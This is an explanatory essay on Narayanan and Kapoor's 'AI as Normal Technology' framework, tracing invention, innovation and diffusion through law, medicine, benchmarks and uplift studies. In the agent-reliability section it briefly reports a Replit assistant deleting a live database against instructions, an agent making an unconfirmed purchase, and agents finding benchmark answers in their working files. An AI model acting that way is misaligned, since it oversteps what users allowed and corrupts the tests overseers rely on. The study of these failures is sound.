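# Invention, innovation and diffusion as separate stages of AI progress

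## What do invention, innovation and diffusion mean when applied to AI?

Economists of technical change commonly divide the life of a new technology into three stages. Somebody works out a new method (invention), somebody turns it into a product (innovation), and use of the product spreads through the economy (diffusion). In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, applied this division to AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that each stage moves at its own speed, and that the later stages are slow enough that AI's large effects on the economy will take decades, however quickly the methods improve.

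"Normal" in the title is a comparison with electricity and the internet, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as normal technologies despite the large changes they brought. They contrast this with the view of AI as an impending superintelligence. Their essay came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, and commentators have paired the two ever since. In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor still listed the essay as foundational on their newsletter's index page, next to pieces that apply its framework to software engineering and law. They are expanding it into a book.

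### The terms

Invention covers new AI methods that widen what AI can do. The usual example is the large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and can then write, summarise, translate and answer questions. Innovation covers the products and applications that people and firms can use. A model on a developer's servers is therefore an invention, and a chatbot or coding tool built around it is an innovation, although in everyday speech people call any newly released model an innovation.

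Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the combined effect of such decisions as the technology spreads through a society, and Narayanan and Kapoor use the term to mean more than growth in the number of users. Paul Ohm highlights their phrase "broader social processes" in his June 2026 review of their work for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. If a technology is disruptive enough, its spread involves changes to how firms are organised, to the law and to what people consider acceptable.

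Deployment is the term most easily confused with diffusion. A company deploys a capability when it makes the capability available, whether or not anybody uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "Deployment is not diffusion" in a September 2025 guide to their essay AI as Normal Technology, published in their newsletter of the same name. A company can make a new capability available to hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but that doesn't show how many of them use it, for how long or for what.

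In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan keeps the three headings but splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and gives one example for each of the four resulting stages.

| Heading | Stage | What happens | Narayanan's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Methods | Researchers extend what AI can do | Large language models |
| Innovation | Products | Developers build something usable | An AI code editor |
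| Diffusion | Early adoption | People work out uses, workflows and risks | Individuals creating simple apps with AI |
| Diffusion | Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms change | "Extreme personalization" |

The last example is hard to understand from the slide alone, but Narayanan's conversation with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, which O'Reilly published in shortened form, helps explain it. A maker of business software now writes one program and sells it to thousands of clients, who adapt their procedures to fit it. Narayanan argues that if AI could produce complex software from a description, it would make little sense to keep selling everyone the same program. Developers would instead work with each client to generate software for that company, a team or even one person. He expects this change to take decades because it means rethinking what business software is, and he thinks the speed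 of improvement in the models has little to do with it.

(In the same conversation he calls the third stage "diffusion" and the fourth "adaptation", whereas his slides put both under diffusion. The slides' usage is the better one to keep, because adaptation is a part of how a technology spreads.)

Narayanan and Kapoor remark in the guide that people who deploy AI for a living already distinguish developing a technology from spreading it. Their framework splits each half again, giving four stages. Development splits into the model and the product, and diffusion splits according to who has to change. Individual users have learning curves, and their habits shift slowly but fairly predictably. Structural, organisational and legal changes often need many parties to act together, so individual willingness to learn is not enough, and their timing is much harder to predict. Their example is American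 air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century even though the costs of not modernising it are enormous and well known.

### One case through all the stages

Ohm illustrates the scheme with legal work. The next version of a large language model is an invention, a new and better legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion is the work of convincing large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor have since worked on the same industry with Justin Curl, a Harvard law student, which makes it possible to take the example further than Ohm does.

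GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, passed the bar exam, a striking result at the invention stage. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recount in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that much of the profession then began to expect AI to transform its work, and law schools started to add AI to their courses. Narayanan replies on his slides that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. The exam result was evidence about a method, but nobody could yet give that method to a solicitor and expect usable research back.

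Somebody therefore has to build the tool. It might search a database of real judgments, show the lawyer where each statement comes from, and keep a client's papers confidential. It also has to cope with hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, which in law can mean citing a case that never took place. Narayanan separates information processing (summarising, translating, searching, redacting) from work that calls for creativity, reasoning or judgment, such as crafting an argument. A product can be good at the first and poor at the second. In February 2026 Curl and colleagues wrote that better models had not yet produced more reliable legal products. They attributed this to the time it takes to adapt workflows and teach users. A research tool's reliability in practice probably does depend on whether the lawyer knows what to check, though it is slightly odd to trace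 a fault in the product to the people using it.

Then a firm adopts the tool by buying it, which a managing partner can do in an afternoon. The firm's lawyers still have to learn which questions the tool answers well. A lawyer who opens it once and goes back to the old database counts as having access, but still works the same way. Early adoption is this period of trial, which ends with lawyers either forming new habits or leaving the subscription unused.

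Adaptation begins when the institutions around the lawyers change, including how firms bill. Large American firms typically charge by the hour, and the median partner at one charged $1,050 an hour in 2024. If the tool halves the time a task takes, the firm can send a smaller bill or do twice as much work. Curl and colleagues expect firms to do a lot of extra work. They distinguish inputs (hours worked), outputs (briefs and contracts written) and outcomes (a dispute settled, a right protected). Clients want outcomes, but hourly billing pays for inputs. And because the result of a lawsuit depends on whether one side's lawyers are better than the other's, two sides that both acquire the tool may produce more paperwork and reach the same result they would have reached without it.

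Curl and colleagues support this with a precedent. Computers made it far easier to search documents during discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side hands over evidence, but they also multiplied the documents to search. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that litigants produce over a thousand pages in discovery for every page that reaches a trial. In large cases, Fortune 200 companies reported average litigation costs of $66 million per company in 2000 and $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues concede that the evidence on discovery is limited and cannot settle what digitisation caused. The precedent shows that lawsuits can become more expensive even as document handling gets cheaper, but not that AI will repeat the pattern.

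If filing a suit becomes cheap, more people will sue. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel, whom Curl and colleagues cite, roughly estimates a two- to fivefold rise in the volume of litigation. Judges could respond by making it harder to get into court, restricting AI, handing cases to assistants, letting people wait longer, or using AI themselves. How the same research tool affects someone who is owed money or facing eviction depends on which response they choose.

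The rules on who may provide legal services matter too. Most American states bar non-lawyers from owning a share in a law firm, and every state restricts the practice of law by unlicensed people. Arizona and Utah loosened their rules as an experiment. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of businesses authorised under Arizona's scheme grew from 19 to 136. In Utah, where the state supreme court tightened the entry requirements after lawyers and commerce groups lobbied against the experiment, the number fell from 39 to 11. Companies in the two states could buy the same AI models over those years. This comparison is about business structures, not AI use, but it does show institutions setting the pace of change, with growth in one state and decline in the other.

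Two features of the legal case complicate the order of invention, innovation and diffusion. First, rules about unlicensed practice affect what developers dare to put in a product, so the law can affect innovation well before anyone adopts the product. Second, some benefits may need very little adaptation. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Clio, a legal software company, in which lawyers billed only 1.9 hours of an average eight-hour day and spent much of the rest finding clients, doing administrative work and collecting payment. An AI system that took over the paperwork could give a small firm more time for legal work without any reform of courts or professional rules.

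### Where the scheme comes from

The separation of invention from innovation goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In his account, people innovate when they find new ways to combine the means of making and distributing goods, and these "new combinations" turn a steady economy into a growing capitalist one (St John, 2026, *Schumpeters Business Cycle Model*). On this view, an invention has no economic effect until someone puts it into practice, and an innovation does not need an invention behind it, since an entrepreneur can also innovate by opening a new market or reorganising an industry. The spreading stage appears in Schumpeter as imitation, in which other entrepreneurs in the sector copy the first one and the benefits then begin to diffuse through the wider economy (Sobel and Clemens, 2022, *The Essential Joseph Schumpeter*). Later economists called the three steps the "Schumpeterian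 trilogy", a label Schumpeter did not use himself.

Schumpeter's category of innovation is wider than Narayanan and Kapoor's because it includes changes in business organisation, which they place at the end of their scheme. A law firm that replaced hourly billing with fixed fees would be innovating in his sense and adapting in theirs.

The study of diffusion as its own subject owes most to Everett Rogers, an American sociologist whose *Diffusion of Innovations* first appeared in 1962. Rogers took an innovation's existence as given and asked how it spread, through which channels, over what time, and among which members of a social system. He grouped people by how early they adopted it, from "innovators" and "early adopters" to "laggards". The total number of adopters typically follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Rogers defined an innovation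 as any idea, practice or object that seemed new to the person considering it, which is a third meaning of the word.

Narayanan and Kapoor place themselves in this second tradition. A footnote to the guide describes their framework as an adaptation of classic diffusion-of-innovations theory, and Narayanan's slides use that theory's name in their headings. The footnote names neither Schumpeter nor Rogers, and one reader commenting on the essay at AI as Normal Technology found it hard to take seriously a piece on this subject that never mentioned Rogers.

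The footnote names Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who studies competition between great powers. Ding argues that, over the long run, a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology (one useful across most of the economy, as electricity was) throughout its economy than from being first to invent it. Narayanan and Kapoor take from him the idea of a gap between innovation and diffusion, which Narayanan also uses when he advises governments to promote diffusion and not innovation.

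### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim

The guide restates the thesis as a claim that a long causal chain connects gains in AI capability to effects on society. "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed," Narayanan and Kapoor write, and they conclude that efforts to secure the benefits and limit the risks should focus on deployment. According to the essay, as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, transformative effects "will be slow (on the timescale of decades)".

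Narayanan and Kapoor call their causal framework almost tautological and say they are making a very weak claim. That is a fair description of the proposition that a technology must reach people before it changes their lives, but not of the claim that this will take decades, which is a forecast and could be wrong. The forecast depends on a further premise, which the guide states in its discussion of economic effects, that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. If that premise holds, we can infer little about the speed of economic change from the speed of AI research. If it fails, and more capable systems turn out to need less training, less redesign of work and fewer new rules, then fast invention could speed up the later stages too.

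Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that their slow timelines do not depend on AI capabilities hitting a wall. When interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, they called the reaction strange, since a weak release should not make their view more attractive, nor a breakthrough less so. They extend the argument even to AI that improves its own design, because they think many of the limits on its power lie outside the system and cannot be removed by redesigning it. They add in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement.

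The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A German-speaking reader of *AI as Normal Technology* asked what evidence would refute its thesis, if slow and fast diffusion, and small and large harms, can all pass as variants of normal technology. Possibly nothing would refute the causal framework, but the forecast is easier to test. Widespread reorganisation of firms and professions within a few years of a new capability would count heavily against the forecast, as would large harms from a model that nobody had yet deployed.

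## What slows each stage down?

Narayanan's World Bank slides list different speed limits for each of the four stages. Herding among researchers slows the development of new methods. The "last mile" of engineering and the need for reliability slow products. Early adopters face learning curves and worry about safety, and adaptation requires new ways of organising work, new laws and new norms. The evidence for these limits is uneven. Narayanan and Kapoor have measured the reliability problem directly, while their case on adaptation relies on a historical comparison with electricity.

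### Methods

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the number of AI papers is doubling in less than two years, but they doubt that this is a good guide to progress. They suggest asking how often a field replaces its central ideas. AI has a poor history on that measure. Researchers sidelined neural networks, the kind of program behind almost all current AI, for many decades. The transformer, the network design that today's language models use, has dominated for most of a decade despite well-known limitations.

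As support, Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. That finding is about research in general, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest only that it may describe AI. Herding also doesn't necessarily mean slow progress, because a crowd of researchers can improve one idea very fast while it still has room to improve. The harm from ignoring the alternatives shows only once that room runs out. It is hard to say today which neglected method, if any, would have beaten the transformer.

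Experiments are also expensive. A lack of adequate hardware, particularly graphics processors, helped delay neural networks, and computing costs still constrain newer approaches, such as letting a model use more computation for each answer. Narayanan and Kapoor see signs that companies now share less of their research, which presumably means that rival teams sometimes pay for the same experiment. Better computers don't make every experiment cheaper. For AI to discover things that nobody has written down yet, such as whether a drug works or what an economic policy does, somebody has to test the drug or policy on people. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't let such trials multiply quickly, and shouldn't.

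Scott Alexander grants the point about herding in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay. He says AI research might become hidebound one day, as any field might, but by every measure it is moving very fast now. Herding is probably the weakest of the limits at present. It also matters least to Narayanan and Kapoor, who say their forecast of slow impact would stand even if methods could improve arbitrarily fast.

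### Products

A model that can do a task still has to be built into a product. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media. Their machine learning has become more general, but engineers still write on the order of a million lines of code by hand, including the business logic and the interface.

Engineers also can't know in advance everything a product needs. Organisations hold much unwritten knowledge, and some hesitate to give AI developers sensitive data. Developers therefore have to put a product into use and see what goes wrong, sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm. Where mistakes have serious consequences, each round of this learning has to stay small. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to explain why self-driving cars took more than two decades.

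Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks "AI as Normal Technology" treats a weakness of current AI as permanent. He argues that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the long feedback loop must come from the amount of data that AI systems need, and he sees no reason to assume that future systems will need as much. This is a good objection to any fixed limit of decades, but a weaker one to the claim that AI needs field experience at all. A faster learner still has to find out how a particular hospital or warehouse operates, and whoever is liable for its errors will want to see a record of safe use first.

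### The capability-reliability gap

Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do at its best and what it does dependably the "capability-reliability gap". The gap matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) begins with a few failures. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

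They argue that the usual tests would miss such problems. A benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, typically measures the share of tasks an agent completes in a single run. An agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks gets the same score as one that fails a random tenth each day, although the first is much easier to work with because its failures are predictable.

To measure the difference, they tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, in which the agent talks to a customer and issues refunds or changes bookings. The team kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each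 agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a 20% probability, changed the data format, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

| Dimension | What the team tested | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way, by similar steps and at similar cost | Modest at best, and larger models often do no better than smaller ones |
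| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request | Most models cope with failures and format changes, but rewording still trips up many |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results | Average confidence has become more accurate, but agents have made little progress in picking out the individual tasks they will fail |
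| Safety | How often an agent breaks the rules of its task, and how badly | Recent models break fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds remain the commonest fault |

The formula for consistent outcomes shows how far these measures differ from accuracy. A task scores (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of its five runs that succeed, so five failures score 1, just as five successes do. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04, close to the 0 that a 50% success rate would give. Robustness is accuracy under disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Predictability is 1 minus the average squared difference, across all tasks, between an agent's confidence and its result (1 for success, 0 for failure). The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes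 a catastrophe in the other 1% would look fine on average.

Over the 24 months, accuracy climbed steadily while reliability rose only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The leaderboard on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which presents the same results, lists accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent was barely better than chance at flagging its own mistakes. On a test of whether an agent expresses more confidence in a task it solved than in one it failed, it scored 0.54, where random guessing would score 0.5.

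An agent can score high on outcome consistency by failing consistently, which is why the least accurate of the fifteen agents has the fifth-highest score. Even the worst agent scores 0.69 overall, so reliability has much less room to rise than accuracy, and a flatter line doesn't by itself prove slower progress. In *New Paper*, the post that announced the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that agents would reach perfect reliability in three years if the trend in their first results continued in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they think getting from 90% to 99% is about as hard as getting from 99% to 99.9%.

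Narayanan and Kapoor are also testing their own claim here, although the team chose its metrics before running the experiments so that its expectations couldn't shape the choice. Four outside readers noticed a mistake in the original formula, which gave zero to every task on which the five runs didn't all agree, so the consistency range of 30% to 75% that circulated with the first draft is obsolete. The team then found that its agents could reach the GAIA answers, both in a file in their working directory and in copies of the benchmark online, and blocked access to both. The general pattern held after these fixes and the addition of newer models. The work is still limited by its use of a single scaffold (the code, prompts and tools around a model that let it act) for each benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues haven't yet tested more advanced scaffolds such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and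 concede that a different scaffold could give very different results.

How much the gap slows a product depends on whether somebody checks the output. Programmers review what a coding assistant suggests, and Rabanser and colleagues think this is why such assistants have spread widely despite imperfect reliability. An agent that issues refunds on its own has nobody to catch its errors. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

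Rabanser and colleagues accept that high enough accuracy would make an agent reliable. For high-stakes work without supervision, they put the necessary accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. The most accurate agent in their tests solved 80% of its tasks.

### Early adoption

People still have to learn to use a dependable product, and habits change slowly even when the tool is free and everybody gets it at once. Developers have started sending staff to help. According to the guide in AI as Normal Technology, OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineers work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on uses like personalised advice about pesticides. OpenAI would be unlikely to pay for this if learning were easy, but the spending also suggests that money can speed up learning.

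Safety slows early adoption too. In an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them, including predictions of crime, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most of these systems use decades-old statistical techniques, mainly regression, which estimates an outcome from a weighted combination of factors. They use relatively few factors, which people chose by hand. More complex methods were rare, and Narayanan and Kapoor found no transformers. They conclude that diffusion in these areas lags decades behind innovation, and that safety is a major reason, because it is harder to foresee how a more complex model will behave in every situation.

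The main example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from Epic, a company that makes software for hospital records. The tool seemed highly accurate in Epic's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Epic had trained it partly on whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. In testing, the tool was therefore partly relying on diagnoses that physicians had already made. That information doesn't exist yet when the tool is used in a hospital to warn physicians before they diagnose sepsis.

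The sepsis case is good evidence that testing can miss a serious fault, which would justify caution. It is less convincing evidence that hospitals are slow, since the tool reached their wards with the fault still in it. In the survey of 50 uses, regression may persist partly because a transformer adds little to a system that predicts one outcome from a few columns of case records. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves ask for more research into why the lag occurs.

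They add that regulation often enforces the safety limit, for example through the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. They see a credible concern that existing rules are onerous enough to produce "runaway bureaucracy". They predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm wherever errors have serious consequences.

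Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, replies that this evidence describes the 2010s. Tools for predicting reoffending or sepsis dominated the debate then because AI looked useful for little else. To adopt one, a hospital had to hold long meetings, pay a vendor millions of dollars, connect the tool to its records and train its staff, and even the most aggressive hospitals are cautious. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious institutions, when the boldest users will determine how fast AI is adopted.

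A chatbot spreads without any of those meetings because anyone can type a question into it, often against company policy. Alexander cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year, and another study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making. Alexander, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, finds the second figure plausible. He and a growing number of his colleagues type in a treatment plan and ask the model whether the plan has any red flags.

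Narayanan and Kapoor's guide in AI as Normal Technology cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but for purposes that included transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

The two figures count different things. Alexander's 76% covers "clinical decision-making", which could include anything from looking up a dose to choosing a treatment, whereas the Association's 12% covers only asking for a second opinion on a diagnosis. A doctor who pastes in a treatment plan, as Alexander does, would count toward the first figure but might truthfully not report the second use, having already settled on the diagnosis. The 12% is therefore closer to a minimum for the use of chatbots in clinical thinking than to a total. The 76% could overstate regular use because, as Alexander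 reports it, it doesn't separate doctors who consult a chatbot every day from those who have tried it a few times. Both figures also date from around 2024, and Alexander was already calling his obsolete in 2025, so neither is a guide to how doctors work in late 2026.

Alexander considers doctors' use of chatbots deeper and more intimate than their use of a program that outputs a probability of sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it sensible, because even an unreliable system can help a doctor catch errors, and they expect malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation to stop doctors from handing over their decisions. Both descriptions could fit a doctor who takes advice from a chatbot and remains responsible for the result. If so, safety concerns slow the use of AI to replace decision-makers far more than its use to advise them.

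Alexander's other examples are bolder. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Its developers took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. This shows that some companies release first and test later, but answering questions on social media is not the kind of high-stakes decision Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. American tariff policy is, and several media outlets reported that AI had plausibly determined the tariffs of April 2025, though the government denies it.

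### Adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor use the economic historian Paul David's study of electricity to show how slow adaptation can be. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station opened in 1882, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Narayanan and Kapoor write that inertia was only part of the reason, because factory owners who did electrify found that it didn't make their factories much more efficient.

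Factory layout delayed the gains from electric power. A steam-powered factory typically ran its machines from one large engine through a system of shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor kept this layout. The gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around the production line. This required new ways of organising work and controlling processes, which firms across many industries had to find by experiment. Workers in the new factories had more autonomy and flexibility, so owners also had to change how they hired and trained people.

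A law firm that buys an AI research tool but still bills by the hour is much like a factory owner who switched to electric power but kept his old drive shafts. The comparison explains why a delay might occur, but not how long it would last. The forty-year delay with electricity is only one case, and reorganizing an office that runs on software may take less time than rebuilding a factory. But billing customs and professional rules can last longer than a factory building.

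In his Second Thoughts essay *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman suggests that believers in faster change might reply that AI may be flexible enough to adapt itself to the job, whereas earlier technologies forced people to rearrange the job around them. Alexander makes the same point when he compares using a chatbot to a lawyer consulting a paralegal. But the first electrified factories also fitted the new technology into their existing workflow, and they gained little from it. The reply is stronger for an AI system that can do all of a paralegal's work, since an electric motor only supplied power. How soon such a system arrives depends heavily on the reliability problem.

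Newman also suggests that nimble start-ups, countries with little regulation, or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could adopt AI quickly and push out more cautious rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect carelessness to hurt firms more than it helps them, and point out that the less careful self-driving car developers, Cruise and Uber's own unit, dropped out.

Regulation sometimes comes too late to slow a technology's adoption. Automated high-frequency trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices, and regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this response as a good example of how to regulate AI when it enters a new high-stakes area. But traders had adopted the technology well before the curbs, which limited later use and did not prevent the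 first accident.

Alexander accepts that some organisations will resist AI for as long as they can, just as some government archives still resist computers. He thinks this makes little difference, because the adopters that matter in his scenario are AI laboratories, governments and armies. His forecast depends only on those few moving fast, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's concerns the economy as a whole. Slow adaptation in the average firm would therefore support their forecast but be only weak evidence against his.

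## How is each stage measured, and what do the measures show?

In his World Bank slides, Narayanan gives each stage its own kind of evidence. Benchmarks measure methods. Uplift studies, which compare people's performance on a task with and without AI, measure products. Surveys count early adopters, and economic statistics should eventually show adaptation. Much of the argument about how fast AI is moving comes from people using evidence from one stage to draw conclusions about another, most often using benchmark scores to draw conclusions about the economy. Benchmark results are plentiful, but careful uplift studies are rare.

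### Methods: benchmarks

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of progress in methods, the time horizon. To build it, METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, on the assumption that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the task's length rises:

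log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log *t*

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which the two terms on the right cancel, so the agent succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its measurements, corrects several misreadings of the term "time horizon". A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of succeeding on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The human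 times are for someone like a new hire or a freelancer, who knows little about the project. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

METR has struggled to find tasks that are hard enough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) announced a larger set of tasks in January, but conceded that even this set had relatively few that the latest models couldn't do. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements and warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

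Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. The earlier plot showed the horizon doubling about every four months, and METR found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did much worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models do badly on open-ended tasks.

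Two outside re-analyses help show how literally to take the time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated them from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight line. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, a longer human time hardly made a task harder for AI. Equal doublings therefore don't represent equal progress. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting the people who failed a task raised the horizons by 28–47%.

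OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help, which is closer to ordinary work. In October 2026 they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The October figures would put the 50% horizon for OpenAI's research work at around two to three hours, far below the 16 hours at which METR's older tasks ran out. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that METR's chart is badly misleading about both current abilities and future growth.

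He is right that people shouldn't read the chart as a description of real research, and METR has said much the same. But the two sets of hours aren't directly comparable, because METR times newcomers, while OpenAI is presumably estimating the time of researchers who know the project and would need fewer hours for the same job. Also, success rates that at least double in seven months don't suggest stagnation.

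Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, which lets it compare models tested on different benchmarks. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 167. The units have no meaning outside the index, so the 17-point difference doesn't show how much more useful the newer model is to a law firm or a hospital. Any bias that the benchmarks share also affects the index.

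METR encountered that bias when it studied how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's version of the index and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

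SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. To test how much it matters that a computer does the marking, METR had four active maintainers of three of these projects review 296 AI-written changes and decide whether they would accept them (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. Since reviewers can be inconsistent, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. They accepted only 68% of those, and METR divided the AI acceptance rates by that figure, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

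Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the automated tests. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The gap also seemed to be widening by almost 10 points a year, but METR calls the evidence for this trend weak, and the trend is no longer statistically significant when only the leading models of each period are included.

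METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a programmer would revise the change after the maintainer's comments, and METR thinks that better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better. If METR is right about prompting, people who build products could close much of the gap between the benchmark scores and the maintainers' judgments.

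### Products: uplift studies

Unlike benchmark scores, uplift studies can show whether a product helps the people who use it, especially if the researchers choose at random which tasks people do with AI. In METR's trial in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and for each task METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

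The slowdown surprised METR because the best models of the time could already solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR now thinks the maintainers' verdicts make the slowdown slightly less surprising. Developers have to repair code that works but falls short of the project's standards, and that can take longer than writing the code themselves.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, and published its results in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited ones needed about 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

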